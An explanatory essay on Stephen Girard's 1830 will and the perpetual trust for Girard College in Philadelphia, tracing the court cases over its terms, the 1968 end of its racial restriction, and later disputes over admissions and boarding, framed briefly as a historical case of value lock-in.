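# Stephen Girard's will and the limits of perpetual value lock-in

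## What did Girard's will require, and what was meant to make it last?

Stephen Girard (1750–1831), a French-born merchant and banker, left most of his fortune in trust to the city of Philadelphia to build and run a boarding school for "poor white male orphans". The school, Girard College, opened in 1848 and still takes pupils. It is a college only in the old sense of a place where children live and study. Girard wrote its terms to hold for ever. The racial restriction lasted until 1968, when federal courts ended it, and several other terms were loosened before or after that. Girard sought extensive dead-hand control, the lawyers' term for the power of people who have died to direct how the living use property. His will also interests people who worry about value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it any longer. That worry now mostly concerns advanced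 AI, but Girard sought the same kind of permanence for one school, using a good lawyer and several million dollars. A long run of court opinions shows how far he succeeded.

Girard came from Bordeaux and went to sea at fourteen. According to Justice Read's 1859 Pennsylvania Supreme Court opinion in *Soohan v. City of Philadelphia*, he received a captain's licence in 1773, made trading voyages between New York, New Orleans and Port-au-Prince, and then rented a store on Philadelphia's Water Street during the Revolution. During the yellow fever epidemic of 1793, which killed more than four thousand people in the city, he helped manage the hospital at Bush Hill and cared for the sick himself. He later opened a private bank. When the federal government could raise only half of a $16 million loan for the War of 1812, he took on the other half, investing some of his own money and reselling the rest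 of the loan, according to Girard College's *Stephen Girard Papers Finding Aid* (2026).

Girard died on 26 December 1831, a childless widower and probably the richest man in America. Estimates of his estate differ. The reporter for the U.S. Supreme Court case *Vidal et al. v. Girard's Executors* (1844) listed American real estate that had cost more than $1.7 million and personal property worth at least $5 million. Girard College estimates the total at about $7.5 million, of which about $6 million went to the city.

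### The terms

Chief Justice Stern recounted in *Girard Will Case* (1956) that Girard prepared the will with William J. Duane, a leading Philadelphia lawyer, over five or six weeks of consultations. Girard signed it on 16 February 1830. In December 1830 he added a codicil (a formal amendment) to cover land he had bought since. A second codicil, in June 1831, moved the future school from a city block to Peel Hall, an estate of about forty-five acres outside the city. The executors proved the will on 31 December 1831, five days after his death.

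*The Will of the Late Stephen Girard, Esq* (Girard College, 2026) opens with smaller gifts that show some of the values Girard was making permanent. He freed an enslaved woman named Hannah and gave her $200 a year for life. He also left more than thirty enslaved people on a Louisiana settlement to the city of New Orleans in trust. A friend could profit from their labor for up to twenty years, after which the city was to sell them. Girard reserved a winter fuel fund and a township school for white recipients, so the word "white" in the college clauses was deliberate.

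Girard set aside $2 million for the college. The city was to build and furnish it from that sum and maintain it on the income from what remained, drawing on the rest of the estate if that income fell short. Pupils had to be poor white male orphans between six and ten years old on entry. If applicants outnumbered places, boys born in Philadelphia came first, then those from elsewhere in Pennsylvania, then New York City, where Girard had first landed in North America, and last New Orleans, where he had first traded. A guardian had to sign over enough authority to stop relatives from withdrawing the boy. Pupils who merited it stayed until they were between fourteen and eighteen, when the city would apprentice them to a trade.

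Girard did not define "orphan". By the spring of 1833, before the school had any pupils, John Quincy Adams, the former president, and Judge Hopkinson were debating the word's meaning by letter. Adams thought the loss of either parent was enough, while Hopkinson thought only the father's death counted. The scholar Francis Lieber, whom the college's first trustees had asked to draft its constitution, sided with Hopkinson. One of his arguments, which Read quoted at length, was that Girard spoke better French than English and may have had the French *orphelin* in mind.

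Girard left far less to interpretation in his instructions for the building. He wanted it built "with the most durable materials, and in the most permanent manner", at least 110 feet by 160, three stories high and fireproof, with no wood except in the doors, windows and shutters. Each floor was to have four rooms at least fifty feet square. Builders were to set chains of inch-square iron bars into the walls at three levels to prevent cracking, and no marble step was to rise more than nine inches. A wall ten feet high was to enclose the grounds. His instructions for the lessons were less strict. He listed practical subjects along with French and Spanish, declined to recommend Greek and Latin, and asked that teachers foster attachment to republican institutions and the rights of conscience.

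The will's term on religion caused the most trouble in Girard's own century. It barred any "ecclesiastic, missionary, or minister of any sect whatsoever" from holding a post in the college or entering its grounds, even as a visitor. Girard wrote that he meant no slight to the clergy. Because so many sects disagreed, he wanted to keep the boys clear of "clashing doctrines and sectarian controversy" until they could adopt "such religious tenets as their matured reason may enable them to prefer". It is odd for such a will to contain a permanent rule whose stated purpose was to leave other people's minds open.

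Girard also barred the city from ever selling his Pennsylvania real estate or leasing it for more than five years at a time, though he told the city to sell his Kentucky property whenever it was expedient. He left "many details" of the college's organisation to the city's judgment but included no procedure for amending the will's terms.

### The protective devices

In a trust, a trustee holds legal title to property but must use it for people or purposes that someone else has chosen. A perpetual charitable trust has a charitable purpose and no end date. Its beneficiaries are a class, such as poor orphans, whose members nobody can list in advance. In Pennsylvania, the Orphans' Court supervises wills and trusts, including charitable trusts, which the state's attorney general has a duty to enforce. Judge Bolger of that court described this duty in *Girard Estate* (1955). The cy pres rule lets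 a court redirect a charitable gift to the nearest workable purpose when nobody can carry out the stated one.

Girard's first safeguard was to make the city of Philadelphia his trustee. The city was a corporation, and its charter of 1789 gave it "perpetual succession", whereas an individual trustee dies and a private board can fall apart or fill up with its members' friends.

The next safeguards concerned money. The city could spend only the income on running the college, never the capital, and had to add any surplus income to the capital. It had to keep the trust's accounts and bank deposits separate from its own. Every year it had to send a detailed account to each house of the Pennsylvania legislature, open its books to a legislative committee on request, and print a summary in at least two newspapers. When the Pennsylvania House Judiciary Committee (1998) opened hearings on the college,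 its chairman still cited the power Girard had given the legislature to examine the trust's books.

The will backed the reports with a penalty that lawyers call a gift over, in which property passes to someone else if the first recipient breaks the conditions. If Philadelphia "knowingly and wilfully" violated the terms, the remainder of the personal estate, with its accumulations, would go to Pennsylvania for canals and other inland navigation. If Pennsylvania misapplied the money, it would go to the United States for the same purpose. This gave the body that inspected the accounts a financial reason to read them closely. Girard also offered the state $300,000 if it passed the laws his Philadelphia street improvements needed within a year of his death. The legislature passed them by April 1832.

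The penalty applied only to that remainder fund. The college kept the rents from Girard's real estate in the city and county of Philadelphia whatever the city did, and the heirs later pointed out that no gift over covered the $2 million either. This made sense if the aim was to punish the city without ruining the orphans. But the city could spend any of the remainder's income that the college did not need on police, public property and lower taxes, so, as trustee, it stood to gain from spending less on the school. Read noted that until 1847 the city drew money from the residuary estate every year for such purposes.

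The safeguards also failed to protect the $2 million, though nobody had rejected Girard's values. Girard had asked for a building without "needless ornament", but the city built a Greek Revival monument designed by Thomas Ustick Walter. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Girard's Bequest* ranks it as the second most expensive building in the country at its completion, after the Capitol. Construction took fourteen and a half years and cost nearly $2 million. The stocks in which the city had invested the fund also fell. Read wrote that "every dollar" had gone by 1859 and the college relied on the residuary estate. He thought a very large part of the fund would have survived if the city had kept to Girard's simple plan and lent the money on safe mortgages.

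### The heirs in court

Some of Girard's relatives, including a brother and a niece who were French citizens, sued in federal court in October 1836. They argued that a city had no power to act as trustee for such a purpose, and that a court could not enforce a gift to "orphans" because the class was too vague. If they were right, the college money belonged to the family. They lost in 1841 and appealed to the Supreme Court, where the famous lawyer Daniel Webster argued their case.

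Webster devoted much of his argument to the ban on clergy, although the city's lawyers pointed out that the heirs had not raised it in their complaint. He argued that the family could defeat an ordinary gift this indefinite, so the college needed the special favour that courts show to charity. Charity in the legal sense, he said, grows out of Christianity. In his view, a school that shuts out ministers of every sect and puts off religion until the boys are nearly grown is not a charity, because it teaches them that religion does not matter. He objected that a preacher could not even visit a sick relative there, and that a graduate with no belief in a future state of rewards and punishments could not swear an oath and so could not testify. Webster traced the idea to Thomas Paine's *Age of Reason* and called the plan a "cruel experiment" on orphans. He also argued that it offended the public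 policy of Pennsylvania, whose common law included Christianity, and that no court could cure the defect by cy pres, because Pennsylvania's courts rejected that doctrine.

Justice Joseph Story, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in 1844, first ruled that the city could hold the property in trust, because its charter let it own land and money and a corporation that can own property can also hold it in trust. Even if the city were unfit, a court would appoint another trustee and the trust would continue. That rule probably did more for the college's permanence than the city's perpetual succession. The heirs also argued that the gift was too vague, and they had a strong precedent in an 1819 decision by the same court striking down a gift to a Baptist association. Story distinguished that case because Virginia, where it arose, had repealed the English charity statute of 1601, and because the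 association was not incorporated. He also cited newly published English records, from which the city's lawyers had drawn some fifty cases, as proof that courts had enforced indefinite charities long before the statute. The heirs replied that only seven of the cases could be shown to predate the Elizabethan charity statutes, which seems a fair point, but it did not persuade the court.

Story's answer on religion was narrower than Webster's attack. He wrote that it was not for the court to decide whether Girard's scheme of education was a good one. Christianity was part of Pennsylvania's common law only in the sense that nobody could maliciously revile it, and the state constitution protected every variety of belief. Girard had excluded clergymen, not Christianity, and nothing in the will stopped laymen from teaching the Bible. The clergy ban therefore survived, but on a mild reading that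 Girard may not have shared. Story expressly left open what would happen to a school founded to propagate deism or "any other form of infidelity".

Story added that if the trusts were valid, only the state, not an heir or other private person, could contest the city's right to run them. More than a century later, Bolger wrote that the decision "probably established the basic principles" of American charitable trust law.

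### The Board of City Trusts

Philadelphia could outlive any individual trustee, but its government kept changing. The city's councils created a board of trustees for the college in 1833, with three-year terms, and abolished it in 1841. In 1854 the state merged the city with the rest of its county. The heirs sued again, and the Supreme Court held that the enlarged city was still the same trustee. *Stewards of Philadelphia's Heritage*, by the Board of Directors of City Trusts, reports that by the 1860s a group of citizens thought the frequent changes in government were causing bad management of the city's charitable funds, and that they lobbied the legislature for a remedy.

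The remedy was a Pennsylvania General Assembly act of 30 June 1869. It kept the city as trustee but required it to act through a board of fifteen: the mayor, the presidents of the two city councils, and twelve other citizens (*53 Pa. Stat. § 16365*). Judges chose the twelve, who held office during good behaviour and could be removed only by a two-thirds vote of the appointing judges (*53 Pa. Stat. § 16366*). The Board of Directors of City Trusts, or Board of City Trusts, still runs the college.

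Opponents argued that the state could not rearrange the trust in this way. Justice Sharswood of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *Philadelphia v. Fox* (1870). He held that the act changed who administered the trusts but "perverts no one of the trusts". But he also wrote that a city is "a mere creature of the state", which the legislature can reshape or abolish as it pleases, and that donors who choose a city as trustee have in substance "trusted the good faith of the sovereign". The trustee Girard had chosen for its permanence therefore depended on the legislature. It was also clearly a public body, which mattered little in 1870 but would matter a great deal to the racial restriction in the 1950s.

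The heirs tried once more after that. In *Girard's Appeal*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania told them that if the trusts were invalid now, they had been invalid in 1844, and the heirs should have made their arguments then. In 1956, Stern reviewed the family's defeats and wrote that they had left Girard's charity "fixed, firm, and immovable as a rock", a phrase borrowed from an earlier Pennsylvania case.

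## How was the racial restriction ended, and why did it take until 1968?

The people who ended the racial restriction wanted the trust to continue without it, unlike Girard's heirs, who had sued to break the trust and take the money. They relied mainly on the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868, more than thirty-six years after Girard's death. They won in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1957, but no Black boy entered the college for another eleven years, because the Pennsylvania courts replaced the trustee and kept the restriction.

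### The state action doctrine

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". The U.S. Supreme Court held in the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883 that it does not restrain private people, so anyone who challenges discrimination under the amendment must show state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. A city's actions count because the state created the city, and a judge's actions count too. State action was obvious in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended lawful segregation in public schools, because government ran the schools.

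State discrimination is much harder to identify when officials help carry out a private choice. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), white homeowners had agreed never to sell to Black buyers. Some owners sold anyway, and their neighbors sued. The Supreme Court held that the agreements violated nobody's constitutional rights as long as people kept them voluntarily, but that a state court denied equal protection when it enforced one against a willing seller and a willing buyer. Girard College also combined private choice with official action, because a city board applied the word "white" that Girard had written in his will.

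### The first suit

On 1 February 1954, William Ashe Foust and Robert Felder, aged eight and seven, applied to the college. Both were poor and fatherless and met every condition except race. The Board of City Trusts rejected them in a letter on city stationery, explaining that, according to its solicitor, it had no power to admit anyone but white boys. The Supreme Court decided *Brown* that May, and in September the boys petitioned the Orphans' Court.

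The city and the state both took the boys' side. Pennsylvania's attorney general, whose duties include enforcing charitable trusts, argued against enforcing the racial restriction in Girard's. The city, oddly, was in effect on both sides of the case. Its mayor petitioned against a board on which the mayor sat by law, and the Board's lawyers signed their brief as attorneys for "The City of Philadelphia, Trustee".

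The Orphans' Court ruled against the boys, and in November 1956 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court affirmed, with only Justice Musmanno dissenting. Chief Justice Stern wrote for the majority that Girard alone had chosen the college's beneficiaries, as any property owner may. Musmanno replied that the majority was defending a right nobody disputed. He argued that Girard could have founded a whites-only school by himself, but could not ask a government to run it and expect that government to ignore its own constitution.

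Stern therefore had to explain why a city board did not count as the state. He argued that the city held Girard's property as a trustee, with the same powers and duties as a private trust company. "Not a penny" of public money had gone into the college, and Philadelphia's 1951 charter did not cover the Board. If the Board were acting as a government, he added, it could rewrite the whole will and admit girls, or children who were not orphans. Musmanno thought the distinction imaginary because a city does not become a private body by managing a trust, any more than it becomes a country club by owning a golf course.

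Musmanno also had better documentary evidence of the Board's ties to the city. Under the 1869 act that created the Board, its directors were to "be considered agents or officers of said city". The city councils had passed 48 ordinances on the college between 1832 and 1869, and the college's tax exemption was worth $550,700 a year. Stern had quoted the 1870 *Fox* decision's description of the Board as "dissociated from the general government of the city". Musmanno quoted the rest of the passage, in which Justice Sharswood compared the Board to a board of police or of highways.

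Stern's remaining argument, which mattered most in the end, was that the boys would lose even if the Board was an arm of the state, because the Orphans' Court would appoint another trustee who could lawfully obey the will. Story had described this remedy in 1844, and the U.S. Supreme Court had repeated it in the 1860s. Stern thought Girard had picked the city only because he needed a perpetual trustee and Philadelphia had no trust companies in 1830. Musmanno answered that Girard had wanted a government trustee for the public scrutiny that came with it, citing the gift over, which named only governments.

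Both men overstated the historical case. Musmanno cited an 1822 New York advertisement for a company offering perpetual trusteeship, but Justice Bell, concurring with Stern, noted that no Philadelphia company had trust powers until 1836. Still, as Musmanno added in a later dissent, Girard could have set up a private board that chose its own successors, like the one at Dartmouth College, instead of choosing the city.

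In *Pennsylvania v. Board of Trusts*, decided on 29 April 1957, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the earlier ruling and rejected Stern's distinction in a few paragraphs. It held that the Board was an agency of the state, so its refusal to admit the boys was discrimination by the state "even though the Board was acting as a trustee". The justices cited *Brown* and sent the case back "for further proceedings not inconsistent with this opinion", but they did not order the college to admit anyone.

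### Thirteen new trustees

The Orphans' Court followed the course Stern had laid out. On 11 September 1957, without a hearing, it dismissed the boys' petitions and removed the Board as trustee of the college. Three weeks later it appointed thirteen private citizens in the Board's place. The judges reasoned that when a trustee does not suit a trust, a court should replace the trustee rather than alter the trust.

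Nobody in the case had asked for the Board to be replaced with new trustees. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown Opinion*, federal appeals judge McLaughlin (1968) later recounted one new trustee's testimony that he had learned of his appointment when an Orphans' Court judge telephoned him. The trustees' oath included a promise to manage Girard's will "in accordance with the way it was written". The boys, the city and the state appealed against the Board's removal, but the Board did not.

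Chief Justice Jones (1958), in *Girard College Trusteeship*, upheld the new arrangement for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. He read the 1957 ruling as a finding about the trustee, not the trust. He pointed out that the U.S. Supreme Court had ordered the University of Texas to admit a Black law student in 1950 but had given no such order here. He conceded that replacing a trustee was an official act. But he argued that the buyers in *Shelley* had a right to own property that willing sellers had offered them, whereas nobody outside the group Girard described had any right to his charity.

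Jones's best argument was practical. No will takes effect until an official admits it to probate, so if official action plus a racial or religious limit were enough to violate the amendment, every charity founded by will for one race or faith would be unconstitutional.

Musmanno dissented again. He wrote that admission was the only question in the case, so a reversal could only mean that the boys should be admitted. In his view, the "further proceedings" were the paperwork that any young pupil needed, such as guardianship and releases from relatives. He also denied that the Orphans' Court could remove the Board, because the 1869 act left removals to the judges of a different court. He noted that six of the thirteen private trustees came from the old Board, including five of the eight members of its executive committee.

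In *Pennsylvania v. Board of Directors of City Trusts* (1958), a two-sentence decision, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal and declined to review the case without giving reasons. It refused a rehearing in October. Declining review implies no view of the merits, but it left the restriction in force.

In November 1959 the Pennsylvania legislature passed an act that gave the new trustees the legal powers they still lacked, including guardianship of the pupils. The state senate's journal records that the act's purpose was to help Girard College. A year earlier, the state's attorney general had asked the U.S. Supreme Court to open the college to Black boys.

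### The protests and the second suit

On 1 May 1965, Cecil B. Moore, a lawyer who led the Philadelphia branch of the NAACP, began picketing the college. Demonstrators marched outside its ten-foot wall for seven and a half months, and Martin Luther King Jr. spoke to them that August.

The pickets stopped in December, when the city, the state and seven fatherless Black boys, suing through their mothers, began a new case. This time they filed in federal court, where the judges who had replaced the Board would not decide the case. William T. Coleman Jr., one of the lawyers for Foust and Felder in the earlier case, represented the plaintiffs.

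In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown*, Judge Lord (1966) set out the plaintiffs' three grounds: the Fourteenth Amendment, cy pres, and Pennsylvania's Public Accommodations Act. The act made it a misdemeanor to turn people away because of race from places open to the public. It covered schools "under the supervision of this Commonwealth" but exempted "distinctly private" places. The act was the simplest route because it did not require proof of state action. Lord ruled that a charitable school for orphans under state supervision was not distinctly private, and in November 1966 he ordered the trustees to stop excluding the boys.

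His order lasted less than four months. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Revelle W. Brown et al*, Judge Kalodner (1967), writing for the majority of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, held that the state courts had already found the act inapplicable. The boys' side had invoked Pennsylvania's civil rights statutes in the 1950s and lost. An issue that lawyers have clearly put before a court counts as decided even if the opinion never mentions it, and federal judges must follow a state's courts on the meaning of its statutes.

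In his dissent in *Pennsylvania v. Brown*, McLaughlin counted five state opinions on the college, none of which mentioned the act. He found only two specific citations of the relevant section in the briefs, both in footnotes. The trustees themselves had asked the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 1966 to settle whether the act applied. In *Girard Clarification Petition*, the court refused and expressly took no view of the merits, although one justice wanted to hear argument. McLaughlin seems right that a court that declines to say whether a law applies has probably not already decided the question. He called the plaintiffs' remaining constitutional claim "a very poor gamble".

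The gamble succeeded, largely because the Supreme Court had widened the idea of state action since 1958. In *Evans v. Newton* (1966), the Court considered a park that a testator had left to the city of Macon, Georgia, for white people only. Macon eventually let everyone in. The park's managers sued, the city resigned as trustee, and a Georgia court appointed private trustees who could keep Black people out. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the park had acquired a "momentum" as a public facility after so many years under city management, and that a change of trustees did not by itself make it private.

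Lord (1967) applied that reasoning to Girard College in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown*, decided on 5 July 1967. He rejected the plaintiffs' argument from *Shelley* because the trustees, unlike the willing sellers in that case, were not being stopped by a court from doing what they wanted. He also considered replacing a trustee to carry out a will ordinary work for a probate court. But he thought the city's long management had made the exclusion look like public policy, and that the state had not done enough since 1957 to correct that impression.

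Lord had plenty of evidence. The Orphans' Court had sworn in these trustees at a special proceeding and required regular accounts from them. Its judges had visited the college in 1959 and 1961, and gave the trustees certificates of appreciation on the second visit. Public school officials had helped the college find applicants, although they must have known that it took only white boys.

The college also still sent reports to the legislature, which Girard had required in order to protect the terms of his will. These reports were now evidence against his racial restriction. The trustees objected that the duty to report came from the will and not from the state. Lord answered that the city's trusteeship had also come from the will, and the Supreme Court had still ruled against it in 1957.

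Lord admitted that the theory behind *Evans* was "somewhat obscure". He also accepted that tax exemptions, which every charity enjoys, could not decide the case alone. The oath and the certificates are stronger evidence, because the Orphans' Court did not treat other trusts that way.

### Three routes to one result

The trustees appealed, and on 7 March 1968 the Third Circuit affirmed Lord's order. None of the five judges dissented, but they wrote three opinions with different reasons.

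McLaughlin, now writing for the court, held that *Evans* governed. He went further than Lord, arguing that the events of 1957 had made the state more involved in the college, since a state court now chose the trustees and could replace them. He called the change of trustees a "set piece maneuver" to get around the Supreme Court's ruling, and cited *Shelley* and other cases in support. He also supposed that Girard, in a changed world, "would be quietly happy" to see the college open to all. Little in the will supports this, and McLaughlin's legal argument does not depend on it.

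Kalodner relied on *Shelley* alone. He wrote that after the 1957 ruling, the Orphans' Court could have told the Board to admit Black orphans. Instead, he reasoned, it removed the Board with the stated purpose of keeping them out, thereby using state power to enforce a racial restriction. Jones and Lord had answered that *Shelley* involved a willing seller. But in 1957 the Board could no longer lawfully refuse the boys, and the city it represented wanted to admit them. They would probably have got in without the court's intervention, so the two cases are more alike than Jones and Lord allowed.

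Judge Van Dusen objected to McLaughlin's harsh words about the Pennsylvania judges and trustees, whom he thought conscientious. He based his vote on *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), in which the Supreme Court had struck down a California measure because it encouraged private discrimination in housing. He thought the change of trustees encouraged discrimination in the same way, since he could find no reason for it except to preserve the word "white". He considered the 1959 act an even clearer example.

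These differences help explain the delay. The argument based on *Shelley* was available from the start, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected it in 1958 and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to step in. *Evans* and *Reitman* had not yet been decided.

The holding covered only a testator who had "deliberately and specially involved the State" in the use of his property. McLaughlin noted in a footnote that "the general topic of the sanctity of wills is not before us". Van Dusen similarly wrote that by choosing a public trustee, Girard "ran the risk" that a change in the federal constitution would one day stop that trustee from obeying him.

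The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and the first Black pupils entered in September 1968. That was 120 years after the college opened, 100 years after the Fourteenth Amendment and 14 years after *Brown*. By then Foust and Felder were in their early twenties.

### If Girard had chosen a private trustee

If Girard had left his money to a private board and given the city and the legislature no role, the Fourteenth Amendment would probably not have applied to the college. In *Evans* the Supreme Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that a testator could leave a school for one race if he "in no way implicated the State" in running it. Lord thought that tax exemption and ordinary state supervision were not enough to make the amendment apply, because otherwise no privately endowed school could discriminate without constitutional consequences.

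However, statutes can bind private schools directly. Pennsylvania's Public Accommodations Act might have applied, since the Third Circuit rejected that claim only because of the 1950s litigation. But private trustees could have argued more convincingly that their school was "distinctly private".

Federal law tightened in 1976, when the Supreme Court held in *Runyon v. McCrary* that the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens, forbids commercially run, nonsectarian private schools to reject children because they are Black. Girard College charges no fees, so its trustees could have argued that a place there was a gift, not a contract. But the college recruited widely and required a boy's guardian to sign away much of their authority over him, so a court might well have found a contract. *Runyon* does not settle the question.

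In *Bob Jones University* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the federal tax authorities' refusal to exempt private schools that discriminate by race. The ruling made discrimination expensive, though not illegal, especially for an endowment as large as Girard's, which Musmanno had put at $98 million in the 1950s. Trustees with a duty to preserve the fund would have had a strong reason to ask the Orphans' Court to drop the restriction. Under a private trustee, the restriction would probably have outlasted 1968, perhaps by ten or fifteen years.

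## When may a founder's terms be changed, and which of Girard's were?

The Constitution overrides any will, so the federal judges who opened the college to Black boys did not have to settle what Girard would have wanted. Under Pennsylvania trust law, however, judges must consider what a founder would have wanted. They can depart from the founder's instructions by cy pres or by administrative deviation, and the outcome depends heavily on which one applies.

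### The two tests

Judge Simpson (2016), in *Estate of S. Girard, Trust for Girard College*, set out both rules as Pennsylvania codified them in 2006. Cy pres, the power to redirect a gift to the nearest workable purpose, applies when the original purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable or wasteful". The philosopher Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, gives the example of Thomas Betton, an Englishman who died in 1723 and left half his trust's income for ever to ransom British slaves in Turkey and Barbary. That slave market disappeared in the 1830s, so without cy pres the money would have gone unspent and accumulated. Traditionally, judges could act only if the founder's terms had become illegal or impossible to carry out, and "wasteful" is a modern addition.

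Under administrative deviation, a court may change a trust's administrative terms but not its purpose, and only as far as necessary to preserve the trust. Before 2006, Pennsylvania courts generally required a change in circumstances that the founder had not foreseen and could not have foreseen. They also asked whether following the term strictly would now frustrate the founder's main aims, and they did not accept convenience as a sufficient reason to change it.

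The statute does not define an administrative term, so Simpson borrowed two definitions. In a 1996 case about the Barnes Foundation, which owns a famous art collection, a Pennsylvania court described such terms as details meant to secure something more important, the benefits the founder wanted people to have. In a 1984 article, the law professor Martin Begleiter classed powers to sell, lease or invest property as administrative. Terms that identify the beneficiaries and fix what they receive are "dispositive", and a court cannot alter them by administrative deviation. By that definition, Girard's limit on leases is administrative, while "poor white male orphans" is clearly dispositive. However, Begleiter found that American courts had expanded deviation from an emergency measure into a broad doctrine that could respond to national economic conditions.

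### Girard's terms, one by one

Courts approved some of the changes to Girard's terms, and the trustees made others themselves. ExplorePAHistory's *Girard College Civil Rights Landmark* describes several of these changes without naming a legal ground, and the table marks the ground for those as "not given".

| Girard's term | Date | What happened | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases of five years at most | By 1956 | Orphans' Court allowed fifteen-year leases on some mines | Administrative change |
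| No sale of Pennsylvania land | By 1956 | Orphans' Court allowed some sales | Administrative change |
| Pupils must be "orphans" | 1859 | Pennsylvania Supreme Court read the word as "fatherless" in *Soohan* | Interpretation of the will |
| Same term | By 1982 for "functional orphans" | Trustees admitted motherless boys and "functional orphans" | Not given |
| Entry between six and ten | After enrollment fell in the late 1970s | Trustees raised the upper limit to fourteen | Not given |
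| Boys only | Suit in 1982, ruling by September 1983, first girls in 1984 | Orphans' Court ruled that the college must admit girls | State equal rights amendment |
| Apprenticeship on leaving | By about 1900 | College taught trades on campus instead | Not given |
| No clergy on the grounds | After 1973 | College revoked the policy | Not given |
| Boarding | 2009 | Board suspended weekend boarding | None; no court approval |
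| Boarding, and schooling until at least fourteen | 2014 and 2016 | Two courts refused to suspend boarding and the high school | Dispositive terms, still practicable |

The property terms were the easiest to change. Stern wrote in 1956 that the Orphans' Court had allowed land sales only because the trust's income had shrunk too far to maintain the college efficiently. The court had allowed longer mine leases because good tenants would not take short ones. Both decisions seem faithful to Girard. Coal royalties helped the college support 1,700 pupils in 1948, and a five-year limit on leases might have cost it much of that money.

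Admitting motherless boys was a bigger step than *Soohan*, which had settled the meaning of an ambiguous word. Once "orphan" meant a fatherless child, admitting other children changed the beneficiaries. A court would normally need cy pres for that, and by the late 1970s it might have had grounds. Enrollment had fallen into the 200s. According to ExplorePAHistory, Social Security and welfare had made it easier for widows to keep their children at home. The college also took "functional orphans", whom Education Week's *Pennsylvania E.R.A Invoked in Challenge To School’s ‘Boys Only’* (1982) defined as children with one parent unable to function as a parent.

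By then the Board of City Trusts was running the college again. Chief Justice Castille (2013) recounted in *City of Philadelphia v. Cumberland County Board of Assessment Appeals* that the private trustees lost their last appeal in May 1968 and within weeks asked the Orphans' Court to dissolve them and restore the Board. The legislature reinstated the Board in an act of 18 July 1969, which also repealed the 1959 law that had helped the private trustees.

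The Board's return probably helped girls gain admission. In 1982 two women's rights groups sued on behalf of Sharone Gray, a twelve-year-old Philadelphian, under a 1971 amendment to the state constitution that protects equality of rights "under the law" regardless of sex. Private trustees could have argued, as they had over race, that they were not the government. Ford (1983), in *Phila. Court’s Ruling Admits Girls To Single-Sex H.S*, reported that the Orphans' Court had ruled in the girls' favor. ExplorePAHistory dates the end of the restriction to 1982, whereas Girard College's *Founder’s Hall Museum* says girls entered in 1984. Both dates can be right if 1982 refers to the legal change. The first girls joined the elementary school, so no woman graduated until 1993.

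The clergy ban ended much more quietly. In 1965 it would have kept Martin Luther King Jr., a Baptist minister, outside the wall even if he had been white. The college still enforced it in 1973, when it barred a priest from a public organ recital. According to ExplorePAHistory, which mentions no court order, the college later let in a Black minister and then revoked the policy. The college therefore seems to have chosen to drop the term that Webster attacked before the Supreme Court in 1844, although the ruling that upheld it still stands.

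### The attempt to suspend boarding

In 2013 the Board asked the Orphans' Court for permission to stop boarding pupils and to close the high school, because it thought the money was running out. The college's money came from coal, rents and the Residuary Fund, the trust's investment portfolio. Coal operations had stopped producing cash in 1997 and were losing about $3.3 million a year by 2007. After the 2008 recession, office tenants left, took less space or negotiated lower rents. The fund fell from $333 million in September 2007 to $197.5 million four years later.

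The Board cut enrollment from 753 to about 300 and still had to sell capital, which Girard had expressly forbidden, to cover the college's running costs. It calculated that the fund would run out within 25 years, not counting repairs to the campus. A complete renovation would cost more than $110 million.

The Board wanted to limit spending to 6 percent of the fund's average value each year and use the coal and rent money to rebuild the fund. That would leave $11.8 million a year for the college. A committee considered thirteen ways to keep boarding but chose a day school, where 425 children in grades one to eight would stay until after an evening meal. Boarding might resume once the fund reached $350 million, at least ten years later. The Board would not say how, telling the court that it "rejects any suggestion that it should publicly announce today" what it would be able to sustain. Nobody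 had studied whether 425 eligible children lived close enough to attend.

Some Philadelphians already distrusted the Board's reluctance to spend. In *Girard College and the Board of City Trusts* (1998), the transcript of a Pennsylvania House Judiciary Committee hearing, Representative Michael Horsey complained that the trust had doubled in ten years while spending on the school had fallen. He put the share of Black or minority pupils at 70 to 80 percent and said that only two Black people had ever sat on the Board. The Board's finance chairman replied that spending more than 5 percent a year would reduce the money meant for future children. The Board had also just approved a $28 million expansion, though Horsey noted that the approval came days after notice of the hearing.

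By the time Judge O'Keefe of the Orphans' Court heard the case in July 2014, the college's finances had improved. Coal was bringing in $2 million a year, and the fund had recovered to $262.2 million. In 2013 the trust had run a surplus of $3.5 million even after setting aside $2 million for building work. The Board's consultant, Howard Brownstein, still thought waiting was dangerous. Two large office leases were due to end in 2016 and 2018, and losing them could push the rental business back into deficit.

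O'Keefe refused the request that August. He held that boarding was more than an administrative detail because Girard had wanted to give poor orphans a home as well as lessons. He also held that the high school was essential because Girard wanted pupils to stay until they could support themselves. The cy pres argument failed because the college could afford both programs that year and for the next few. The Board had weakened its case by calling the suspension temporary, which implied that boarding was not permanently impracticable.

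O'Keefe also found that Girard had expected the trust's income to vary. The will required the city to admit as many boys as the income would support, so when money was short, the city was to take fewer boarders. Enrollment had changed accordingly, rising from 95 in 1848 to 1,700 a century later and falling to 285 by 1985.

Simpson affirmed the decision for the Commonwealth Court, one of Pennsylvania's appeals courts, on 21 January 2016. The Board argued that O'Keefe should have asked whether the college could survive in perpetuity rather than whether it could pay next year's bills. Simpson answered that O'Keefe was entitled to trust the near-term figures over the Board's "dire long-term predictions", especially because he had left the Board free to apply again.

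The Board was right that a test that looks only a few years ahead is a poor fit for a perpetual fund, which can shrink beyond rescue long before any single year's budget fails. But it was asking to give up the most distinctive part of the school with only a vague promise to restore it, and the Board's finances were improving at the time.

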